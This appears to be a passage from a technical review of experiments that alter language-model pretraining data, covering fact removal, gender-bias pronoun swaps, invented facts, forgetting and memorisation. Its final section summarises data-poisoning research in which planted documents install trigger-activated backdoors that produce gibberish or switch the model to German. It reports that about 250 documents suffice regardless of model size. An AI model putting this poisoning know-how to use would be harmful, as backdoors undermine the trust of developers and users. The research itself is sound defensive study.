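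Scores on both tests fell at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models changed most, though they were more biased at the start. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the correlations in their data more strongly. Performance on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, got only slightly worse. The paper shows the sizes of the bias effects only in graphs and reports no repeated runs.

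The WinoBias result may only reflect a general preference for "her". The swap only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, so the models trained for 10,000 steps on text with hardly any masculine pronouns. A model that always answered "her" would match the stereotype for mostly female occupations and contradict it for mostly male ones, so with equal numbers of each it would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. The largest model's fall below 0.5 is harder to explain this way. Separate scores for the two groups of occupations would help to test this explanation.

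Swapping pronouns at random in both directions, as Sellam and colleagues did, would avoid the problem. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), an earlier study of BERT, instead trained on both the original and the swapped version of each sentence, which keeps the two genders balanced. It also found that the tests that improved most all used the same list of gendered words as the swap, so an improvement on one test may not carry over to others.

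The main worry with CrowS-Pairs is noise. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues scored the ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs, each with a different seed, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). The gender scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The score also fluctuates within a single run. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 57.8% at step 109,000, 60.9% at step 116,000 and 57.5% at step 123,000. A drop of two or three points in one resumed run could therefore be chance. Biderman and colleagues noticed these fluctuations and left open whether the bias was really changing or the test was unreliable.

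The change went in the same direction across four model sizes and two tests, so the swap probably still had a real effect. Yahia and colleagues found that bias scores rise fastest early in pretraining and then stay roughly level. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the rise happened within the first 7% of pretraining. The Pythia experiment suggests that the score stays level at least partly because the data stay the same, and that early text doesn't fix a model's bias for good.

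### A method in three stages

Nadkarni and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. The researcher first selects test items on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at the end of the window. The next stage is to find the documents in the window that might have caused it. Finally, the researcher edits those documents and repeats the training. If D is the set of documents in the window and g is the edit, the new data are

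D′ = { g(d) if d matches at least one selected item, otherwise d, for every d in D }

They applied this to the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, using windows of 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The smaller model's early checkpoints were too far apart, so they trained it again from scratch for 10,000 steps on the original batches and saved it every 500 steps. The smaller model's experiments therefore start from checkpoints of this repeated run rather than the developer's.

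The first experiments tested facts from the ParaRel dataset that have a subject and an object, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They used 12 types of relation and had the model rank a list of possible answers. A fact counted as newly learned if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, got it right at the end of the window, and kept getting it right until step 10,000 (or 30,000 for the larger model). The last condition was meant to exclude lucky guesses.

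To suppress learning, they replaced matching documents with unrelated ones from the batches just after the window. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals, so the rest of the text barely shifted position. They tried a narrow definition of a match, which required the document to contain both the subject and the object, and a broad one, which required only one of them.

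| Model and window | Facts tested | Documents replaced, narrow match | Documents replaced, broad match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

(The broad match used five fewer facts in each of the 1B windows.)

Every condition, including the control rerun, had five runs. Replacing the narrow matches lowered accuracy in every window, but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation. Replacing the broad matches suppressed learning completely.

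The narrow result is more interesting because the model got all of these facts wrong at the fork point, yet got many of them right by the end of the window without any document in which the search had found both names. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may have used earlier batches or connected the two names through other documents. The threshold effect from the previous section could also contribute. Earlier text may have brought Athens up to second place, and almost anything in the window could then have moved it to first.

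The broad edit is harder to interpret because it replaces so much text. The object is often a country, such as Canada or Russia, and removing every document that mentions it takes out a lot of ordinary text. In the first 7B window, the edit replaced 53% of the tokens.

The reverse experiment moved matching documents from the following batches into the window. This replaced 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents and raised accuracy on facts the model would otherwise have learned slightly later, though never to 100%.

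### Was it the facts or the disturbance?

To check for a general loss of ability, Nadkarni and colleagues tested all the other ParaRel items as controls, and accuracy on them hardly changed. They also tried replacing the matching documents with ones about the same kind of relation but different names. For a fact about Athens and Greece, for example, the model might read about other capitals instead. This had a similar effect to unrelated replacements, so the effect depended on the particular pair of names.

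The control items are an imperfect comparison for newly learned facts. Many are facts the model still gets wrong, so it can't do any worse on them, or facts it has known for longer. Newly learned facts may be easier to lose, and if so, any large change to the data could push some of them back below the threshold.

Replacing the same number of documents at random would test this. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar control for continued pretraining on Persian text. Removing the evidence for a set of facts took out 8.50% of the tokens and lowered accuracy. Removing 7.79% at random, with the evidence left in, made almost no difference. A general disturbance is therefore a less likely explanation for the effects of the narrow edits, which replaced at most 8.5% of the tokens, but this result is weak evidence about an edit that replaces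 half of them.

Another solution is to select twice as many newly learned facts and toss a coin for each to decide whether to remove its documents. The removed and kept facts would then be equally fragile and would go through the same disturbed training run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) also randomises, but it inserts documents instead of removing them, and each inserted document has a matched partner that is left out. It resumes OLMo 2 1B at the start of midtraining, the late stage on a different data mix, and repeats all 23,852 steps with the documents inserted. It compares the result with the developer's published run, which saves a control rerun. This would be much riskier without random assignment, which should make hardware differences affect inserted and left-out documents alike.

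### Perfect scores that a rerun can't match

Nadkarni and colleagues next used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two science datasets, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many of these questions have no obvious pair of names to look for, so the team ranked documents with two search methods. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. DPR uses neural networks to turn the question and the document into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The team replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question and ran each condition three times. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation across runs.

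| Model | Dataset | Questions | Control reruns | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 160 | 89.8% ± 0.8 | 76.0% ± 0.6 | 86.0% ± 2.8 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 47 | 88.7% ± 2.0 | 70.2% ± 3.0 | 78.0% ± 2.0 |
| 1B | SciQ | 424 | 89.8% ± 1.4 | 48.3% ± 2.3 | 59.4% ± 5.7 |
| 7B | MMLU | 77 | 84.8% ± 3.7 | 46.8% ± 2.1 | 57.1% ± 6.5 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 50 | 78.0% ± 4.9 | 65.3% ± 4.1 | 70.0% ± 1.6 |
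| 7B | SciQ | 353 | 80.6% ± 2.5 | 50.6% ± 2.4 | 55.0% ± 1.6 |

The most important column shows the control reruns. The model that Nadkarni and colleagues used to select the questions scored 100%, because they kept only questions it answered correctly. When they repeated the same training on the same data, the score fell to between 78% and 90%.

This is regression to the mean. Suppose that 100 questions each have a 90% chance of coming out right in any given run, and another 100 have a 30% chance. The first run gets about 120 right, 90 from the first group and 30 from the second. On those 120, a second run should get 81 + 9 = 90 right, or 75%. The model has not become any worse, but the selection included 30 questions on which the first run was lucky. In general, if p is a question's chance of coming out right, the expected score in the rerun is

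Σp² / Σp

with the sums taken over all the questions in the original pool. It reaches 100% only if every question is either certain to come out right or certain to come out wrong.

A researcher who compared the edited run with the run used for selection would count this fall as an effect of the edit. For the 7B model on OpenBookQA, replacing the DPR matches would seem to cause a 30-point drop, but the control reruns also drop by 22 points. For the 1B model on SciQ, replacing the BM25 matches would seem to cause a 51.7-point drop, but 10.2 points of that occur without any edit. The effect of the edit is the difference from the control reruns, 41.5 points, which is how Nadkarni and colleagues report it.

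Ten of the twelve drops are larger than chance would easily explain, according to the t-test used earlier for three runs of each kind. The exceptions are the DPR drops of 3.8 points for the 1B model on MMLU and 8.0 points for the 7B model on OpenBookQA. The test accounts only for variation between runs, and the OpenBookQA sets are so small that one question is worth about two points.

Selection works in the other direction when the aim is to promote learning, because those questions were ones the model still got wrong. The control reruns scored 11.9% to 21.3% on them, below the 25% to 28% from always choosing the most common answer. Adding BM25 matches raised the 7B model's OpenBookQA score from 14.9% to 34.5%, a gain of nearly 20 points. Comparing the new score with always choosing the most common answer would understate that gain as 7 points.

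BM25 had the larger average effect in every comparison, probably because it found better documents. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the 20 highest-scoring documents for each question or fact in the 1B experiments. Between 10% and 61% of these documents contained enough information to give the answer, depending on the dataset and search method, and DPR did worse than BM25 on every dataset. So most of the documents they replaced probably didn't state the fact directly, and some documents that did may have stayed in the window. Either problem could explain why the model still learned so much.

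### Pronouns again, near the start

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the pronoun experiment with a more precise edit. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model showed bias, and ran separate experiments for mostly male and mostly female occupations. The swaps changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens.

Their version of WinoBias is also a better test. The model reads a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun and has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. Both possible answers are occupations, so a general preference for "her" doesn't help. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and the same sentences with the other pronoun.

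Bias fell in both models and for both groups of occupations. The smaller model was more biased and changed more. Compared with the Pythia result, this is better evidence that text about an occupation affects the gender a model associates with it. However, the selection of sentence pairs is a severe problem. The experiment used only pairs in which the model was right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other, so the starting bias was 100 points by definition. Even a model with no overall bias would show this pattern on some pairs by chance, and the bias on those pairs would shrink in any rerun. The control reruns correct for this on average, but the 7B results are based on only 29 pairs for one group and 18 for the other.

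All these windows come very early in pretraining. The latest ends at step 6,000, about 0.3% of the way through the smaller model's pretraining, based on Yahia and colleagues' step counts. Nadkarni and colleagues chose this period because the models were improving fastest and there were many newly learned items to test. Small disturbances are also most likely to grow during this period, and the model has had little earlier text to learn from. Later in training, it would have seen most common facts many times, so removing them from a single window would probably have much less effect.

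The experiments also stop at the end of the window. A suppressed fact would probably come up again soon, since the experiments that promoted learning took their matching documents from the batches just after the window. So the results show that removing documents can delay learning by at least a few hundred steps, but not that the finished model would lack the fact.

### Removing the text from the whole run

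Two earlier studies altered the data throughout training, which avoids this problem but takes much more compute. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA by how many C4 documents mentioned both the main name in the question and the answer. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each group and removed all the documents that matched them.

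Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It changed little on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly. Kandpal and colleagues chose questions by document count, not by whether the model answered them correctly, so regression to the mean can't explain the drop.

The study has other weaknesses. The removal cut about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The study had no random removal for comparison and only one model of each kind. The matching was also imprecise. In a hand-checked sample, 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information.

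Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) used a much cleaner intervention in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, which studies whether BERT chooses the right verb form, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training text, then put back a fixed number of sentences for each form of each verb. They trained a new model for each of nine amounts, from 1 to 10,000. The size of the training set changed by less than 1%, and general accuracy was almost identical at the two extremes (59.91% and 59.96%).

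Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. The models needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. In further runs, Wei and colleagues kept the frequency of one form of each verb constant and made the other form more common. The models made more errors on the first form. Removing documents can therefore affect a model in two ways, by taking away evidence for the right answer and by changing how common competing answers are, and the one-way pronoun swap in Pythia did both.

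In both the from-scratch and resumed experiments, text mentioning the relevant words caused part of the behaviour, and the effect was specific enough to measure. The experiments don't establish that removing documents from a short window of training gives an accurate estimate of the effect's size. Kandpal and colleagues removed the matching documents from the entire run, so the model could not have learned the facts from them earlier or later, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues removed them only from a short window. The models, questions and search methods also differed. A direct test would remove the same documents from a window and from a full run of the same model, then compare the two drops in performance on questions chosen without looking at either result.

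## Adding new facts to a resumed run

When researchers remove documents from a window, the model may still know the facts from text before the fork point or infer them from other documents. Invented facts avoid both problems because the model can only learn them inside the window. Researchers also know exactly when and how often the model trains on these facts. They don't have to select questions based on how a model answered them, so regression to the mean isn't a concern.

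### The fortieth government of Mars

Chang and colleagues ran an early, detailed experiment of this kind in 2024. They used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data while resuming OLMo's training at the full batch size of 2,048 sequences. They put each passage at the start of a sequence and cut the same number of tokens from its end.

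Every passage came with 15 test sentences whose last few words were missing. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases of those, and five required the model to combine several facts. The score was the log probability of the missing words.

One group of 40 passages appeared only once. Another 40 appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. The last 40 followed the same schedule but with a new paraphrase each time. After 1,000 steps, the run continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

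The log probability jumped after every exposure. It peaked within about 50 steps instead of immediately, because of Adam's running averages. It then fell until the next exposure but stayed above its earlier level, so the gains accumulated. The gains were largest for the copied sentences and smallest for the combined facts.

These measurements compare the model with its own state before the first exposure, not with a control rerun. Some of the missing words are ordinary phrases, such as the names of two of Jupiter's moons, and their probability could drift a little during any training. Drift can't explain the sudden jumps at the steps where the passages appeared, but it could affect the slow decline afterwards.

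### How long a fact lasts

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculate the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log probability, and "before" means before the first exposure. R falls in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

They call this a power law, although the formula describes a logarithmic decline. For identical copies in the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 on the copied sentences, so the model lost a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between 100 and 1,000. A single direction in the earlier illustration would fade exponentially, but a mixture of many directions fading at very different speeds could produce a curve like this.

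Extending the line to zero suggests that the gain would disappear after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues propose that a model never learns a fact that appears less than once in that interval, which could explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects. But their measurements stop about 1,600 steps after the last exposure, roughly a fifteenth of the way to the estimated point. They also didn't test whether the models could produce the answers.

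With batches of 128 sequences, the estimate fell 37-fold, to 2.8 billion tokens. Most of that difference arises because each step covers a sixteenth as much text. The gain would last about 10,800 steps instead of 25,000. These runs also started with an empty optimiser state, which made the first steps unstable. A small-batch experiment is therefore a poor guide to how long a fact would last in the original run.

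Identical copies raised all three kinds of score more than paraphrases did, but their gains faded faster and the two groups ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. But at the latest checkpoint, the gain on combined facts faded faster with paraphrases (a = 0.19) than with copies (0.16), and with batches of 128 there was little difference.

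### Memorising text word for word

A model can learn a fact without being able to recite the passage it came from. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied recitation in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by inserting passages into Pythia's training data. They used real text published after the Pile was collected and checked that the Pile had no long overlaps with it. They also trained a control model on the same data without the passages.

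In one experiment, researchers put a passage in the first batch after step 80,000 and trained for 200 steps. With batches of 128, even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite only about 12 tokens of the passage at its best, and about 5 if the passage's tokens had been shuffled. Larger batches led to less memorisation. The researchers concluded that models up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure at the batch size originally used to train Pythia.

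This resumed run differed from the original in that the optimiser state was empty, the learning rate was about twice as high, and the sequences were only 224 tokens long. Each of these differences should have made memorisation easier, so they strengthen the negative result. This includes the empty optimiser state, because the oversized first update it caused came from the batch with the passage.

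The finished Pythia model can reproduce some sequences that seem to occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined a sample of these and found that 54% followed templates, such as standard computer code. Most of the others were variants of common text or continued an obvious pattern, such as a list of numbers. Checkpoints saved before a sequence appeared in training could often already produce it or something close to it.

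Bordt and Pawelczyk later confirmed this by training a model on data without any exact copies of 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 had apparently memorised. The model could still complete a significant share of those sequences. The control model in the Pythia experiments supports the same conclusion, since it correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had supposedly memorised.

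Huang and colleagues also inserted passages repeatedly into runs resumed from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. The later checkpoints memorised longer stretches, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more from 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter one did from 40. These runs differed even more from the original training. Each batch had 40 to 128 sequences of 256 tokens, which is between 1/205 and 1/64 of the tokens in a Pythia batch. Every checkpoint of a given model trained at the same learning rate and on the same background text, taken from steps 80,000 to 82,000.

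They also had to rebuild the optimiser state by training from an earlier checkpoint on a million sequences. They used the same state for every checkpoint in a comparison, though it can't suit all of them equally well. They tried one state from near step 0 and another from near step 80,000, and the choice didn't affect which checkpoints memorised most.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed memorisation during Pythia's original run and found that much of it happens early. This doesn't contradict the earlier result from Huang and colleagues, who kept the learning rate and number of exposures equal. In the original run, sequences that occur often can reach many exposures early, when the learning rate is also high. The newer study left out Adam's average gradient and estimated the average squared gradient, on the grounds that Pythia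 has no public optimiser states. EleutherAI now provides all the optimiser states for Pythia 1B, the study's main model.

### An invented taxonomy

In October 2026, Sobotka and colleagues asked whether a model extends a new fact to related things, as people often do. Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will expect sparrows to have it too but be less sure about whales.

The experiment used eight entities with made-up names, arranged at the ends of a three-level tree. Entities closer together in the tree share more properties, with six for siblings, four for slightly more distant pairs, and two for the rest. The training text consists of sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", in 30 different phrasings. It never mentions the categories, so the model has to infer from these sentences which entities belong together.

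One entity also has an extra property P, which the text never attributes to its sibling, the target. The six entities in other categories each have an extra property of their own, C₁ to C₆. The score is

induction advantage = average over prompts of [ log p(P | target) − average of log p(Cᵢ | target) ]

A positive score means the model extends the sibling's property to the target more readily than it does the properties of more distant entities. Ten of the twelve test phrasings didn't appear in training. Sobotka and colleagues ran each experiment with three sets of made-up words.

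For 5,000 steps, every batch had 28 ordinary sequences and four about the taxonomy. Another 5,000 steps of ordinary text followed. The score became clearly positive in both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, and the effect disappeared without the shared properties. A clustering method could also reconstruct the whole tree from OLMo 2's internal representations of the eight names, and most of it from Pythia's. It couldn't do this before the models trained on the taxonomy.

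Later fork points gave higher scores in both model families, with a few exceptions. Larger models scored lower, across sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately, which makes them less likely to learn the pattern behind the facts. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

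These models differed in learning rate as well as size, because each kept its own rate and larger Pythia models generally train at lower ones. The trend is also clearest at the extremes, and the largest Pythia model compared, with 2.8 billion parameters, has faults in its public files. It would be worth checking which version of that model the study used.

Once training on the invented text stopped, the model lost both the facts and the generalisation within a few hundred steps. This confirmed the forgetting that Chang and colleagues had seen with single facts and showed that the model also forgets the structure that connects them.

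In another experiment, the models learned one taxonomy and then a conflicting one that used the same names. They learned the second less well than models that had never trained on the first. Text from before a fork point can therefore make a model less responsive to an intervention, even when its ability to learn that kind of material is intact.

### What the batches of 32 leave uncertain

Every fact appears at least once per step, so with batches of 32 the model trains on it about 32 times for each 1,024 sequences. Chang and colleagues, by comparison, used ten exposures in 1,000 full batches. Sobotka and colleagues tried showing the facts less often, but the models then failed to learn them and so had nothing to generalise from.

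In the check at Pythia's original batch size described earlier, the 160-million-parameter model again gave the highest probability to the facts in its training text, a lower probability to the sibling's property, and the lowest to the properties of distant entities. All three probabilities were lower than with small batches.

This is good evidence that the basic result doesn't depend on small batches. But the check didn't cover the effects of the fork point or model size, which were measured only with batches of 32. Sobotka and colleagues warn against comparing scores between batch sizes, because the size of the advantage is less stable than the order of the three probabilities. A trend across fork points also depends on the size of the advantage, so repeating one early and one late fork at the original batch size would be a useful test.

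The speed of forgetting may be the result least likely to hold in other training runs. A few hundred steps at this batch size cover only about as much text as ten steps of the original training. In the OLMo experiment, which used the full batch size, about a third of the gain remained after 1,000 steps, judging by the fitted line. That model was more than forty times as large as Pythia 160M, so batch size may not fully explain the difference.

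### Do later checkpoints learn new facts better?

Chang and colleagues found that, between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training, each exposure to a new fact raised the log probability by no more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. This was also true in extra runs that trained every checkpoint at the same learning rate, though those runs used batches of 128. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one.

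Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained four OLMo 1B checkpoints for 1,600 steps each on medical abstracts mixed with the same kind of fictional passages. The table shows the percentage improvement in log probability on the fictional facts.

| Peak learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 |
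|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ (main setting) | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |

Later checkpoints learned less in the main setting, but this decline disappeared at the lowest learning rate. According to the values that Chang and colleagues list, the main setting's learning rate is close to the one used in the original training run at step 118,000, but about 1.7 times the one used at step 369,000. The gap is larger still at the last two checkpoints. Much of the decline may therefore come from suddenly raising the learning rate, which Gupta and colleagues had already shown to be disruptive in Pythia.

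The later checkpoints also lost more of their general ability at every learning rate. At the lowest rate, average scores on six standard tests fell by 2.4% for runs started from the first checkpoint and 7.3% for runs started from the last. But these runs used a new schedule, batches of 128 and mostly medical text, so they were continued pretraining, not resumed runs. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this also happens during pretraining itself.

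They attribute the decline to a drop during training in what they call knowledge entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its activity over the units of its feed-forward layers, which are thought to store much of its knowledge. Knowledge entropy and learning have a correlation of 0.94, but any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. The more convincing evidence is that boosting the least active units in the final checkpoint made it learn better, though the same change harmed the overall performance of earlier checkpoints.

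Kim and colleagues found that learning improved as training went on in Pythia 1.4B. They suggest that Pythia, which trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo, stops before the decline would begin. This explanation fits the memorisation results in Pythia, but not the taxonomy results in OLMo 2 1B, where the score generally kept rising over a much longer run.

However, the studies measure different kinds of learning. A later checkpoint may be no better than an earlier one at learning a stated fact, but better at inferring what follows from it. A claim that late training data matter more, or less, therefore applies only to the kind of learning the experiment measured and the learning rate it used.

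### The same experiment with the original state restored

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether restoring the original state changes the answer. The researchers collected 36 real research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's data cutoff. They searched the pretraining data for titles and sample sentences and found no matches.

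The experiment tested whether a model learns a document's content best from repeats of the document, from the document plus nine paraphrases, or from "auxiliary views", which explain the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter, or questions and answers. Each option used the same number of tokens about the document, and this material appeared in each of 100 training steps alongside ordinary text.

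Most of the experiments used ordinary continued pretraining, with a new learning-rate schedule and batches of 256. Lee and colleagues then repeated the comparison by resuming OLMo 2 7B from step 925,000. They restored the optimiser state, schedule and data stream, and used batches of 1,024. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts and about inferences from them.

| Training text | Ordinary, facts | Ordinary, inferences | Resumed, facts | Resumed, inferences |
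|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document repeated | 39.9% | 43.5% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Document and paraphrases | 40.3% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Document, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.7% | 45.9% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 41.3% | 49.2% | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The ordinary figures come from a version with half as much auxiliary text and are each run's best accuracy, while the resumed figures are from the final step, so the size of the gains can't be compared between the two set-ups. With the full amount of auxiliary text, the ordinary runs scored 39.8% on facts, against 37.7% with paraphrases.

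The main conclusion held in both set-ups. Auxiliary views beat paraphrases, and using them alone gave the highest accuracy. The main exception in both was that models trained only on auxiliary views gave a lower probability to the exact wording of stated facts, although they were better at choosing the right answer.

In the resumed runs, adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised the score on inferences by 7.5 points, or about 24 of the 322 questions. Repeating the document and paraphrasing it gave scores that differed by about one question. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs of this comparison, so the small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

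It was also a fairly gentle test of the original state. The ordinary runs peaked at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that Lee and colleagues give for the 7B model's own training, so they avoided the large jump in rate that complicates Kim and colleagues' results. The checkpoint, optimiser state, schedule, data and batch size all changed together, so some of their effects could have cancelled out. Lee and colleagues caution that 100 steps from a late checkpoint may not represent training from scratch.

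Batch size did affect whether paraphrases worked better than exact copies. In a smaller experiment with six documents, paraphrases helped the 7B model at a batch size of 64, where performance collapsed after about 20 exposures to exact copies. Most of the advantage was gone at a batch size of 256, and the resumed runs, which used 1,024, showed no consistent benefit.

Lee and colleagues use this to explain why paraphrases gave weak results in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which had batches of 2,048, but a large benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 work, which had batches of 96. The explanation is plausible, but the number of repetitions could also account for some of the disagreement, because Chang and colleagues stopped after ten exposures, too few for the collapse to begin.

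## Data poisoning tested in resumed runs and from scratch

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Souly and colleagues could compare their resumed runs with models trained from scratch. They studied the same question about data poisoning in 72 such models and in a series of resumed runs on Pythia. They said the resumed runs could test how well resuming approximates full pretraining.

Souly and colleagues studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. They focused on backdoors, which stay hidden until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a certain share of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

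### How many documents it took from scratch

The new models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training data. The two smaller sizes also had versions that trained on half or twice as much text, and every combination was run with three random seeds.

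The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already means clearly degraded writing. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

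Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes when the attack began to work in the runs with 250 documents. The last column shows that point multiplied by 250.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Attack begins to work | Poisoned documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% of the way through | about 190 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | about 110 |
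| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | about 140–150 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | about 140–150 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed fewer poisoned documents. So the number needed varies a little, but it doesn't grow with the amount of training data. Halving or doubling the text for a given model size also made little difference.

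Models respond to poisoned documents only past a threshold. The runs with 100 documents ended just before the larger models began to respond. A resumed run with too few documents could therefore show no effect, and researchers could not extrapolate from that result to the effect of 250 documents.

The backdoor also built up even though poisoned documents were widely spaced, at about one per billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model. If the model had forgotten each one before the next arrived, the total number of poisoned documents could not have mattered. Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain from an invented fact lasts about 105 billion tokens in OLMo, so slow forgetting is a plausible explanation for the buildup.

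### The same question in Pythia

For the resumed runs, Souly and colleagues used the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They resumed training mostly from step 71,000 and restored the optimiser state and batch size. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, and the success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which it switched.

They chose language switching partly because they could measure it straight after the window. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be detected only after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining will often continue a harmful text anyway. Language switching also suits a resumed run because an ordinary Pythia model rarely does it unprompted. A control rerun would therefore score close to zero, and run-to-run noise could not produce a success rate of 90%.

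The main runs lasted 100 steps. Poisoned sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came every step, every second step or every fifth step. Another set of runs lasted 300 steps, with 0.1% to 5% of all sequences poisoned. Attack success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned sequences the model had seen, and the amount of clean data between them had little effect.

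The model needed more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger share of each batch. Five batches at 10% contain as many poisoned sequences as one batch at 50%, but produce five weight updates instead of one. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Adam probably contributes, because it limits how far one unusually large gradient can move a weight. The from-scratch runs would not have shown this effect, because their poisoned documents were so sparse that two would rarely share a batch.

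### Three fork points

To test whether earlier clean training protects a model, Souly and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten fully poisoned batches. With the same fixed learning rate, the attack had a high success rate on all three models after four batches. Repeating the test at the original learning rates gave similar results, though those from step 35,000 were noisier.

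They fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

They describe b as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches their results only if b counts fully poisoned batches. It then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The formula has no term for the amount of clean data, but they point out that many formulas can fit the same range of results.

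The test was also fairly coarse. Each batch adds 1,024 poisoned sequences, so if one model needed 3,200 sequences and another needed 4,000, both would appear to need four batches. The test could easily miss a small protective effect of earlier clean data.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the timing of the poisoned examples did matter. Twenty were enough for the attack to work at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean examples. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when the model had trained on less clean data first. They have no firm explanation for this. Fine-tuning differs a good deal from pretraining, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the fork point never matters.

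Fully poisoned batches are also unusual because they contain no clean sequences for comparison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. The model never did so when trained on these examples alone. When they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72% of the time. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

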